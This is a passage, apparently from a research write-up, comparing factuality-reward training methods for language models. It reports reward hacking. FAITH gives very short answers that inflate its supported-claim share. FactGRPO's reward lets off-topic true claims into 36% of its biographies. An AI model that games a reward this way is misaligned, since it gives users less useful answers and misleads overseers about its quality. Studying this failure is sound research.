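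Another method, FAITH, produced very short answers, which factuality rewards can encourage. It had the highest share of supported claims on biographies, but its answers averaged only 0.4 supported claims each. A third, FactGRPO, rewarded supported claims even when they were off topic, and 36% of its biographies contained such claims. These models were small and had less training than those in the original papers, so the methods might work better at full scale, but FactGRPO's rule would still reward true claims that are off topic.
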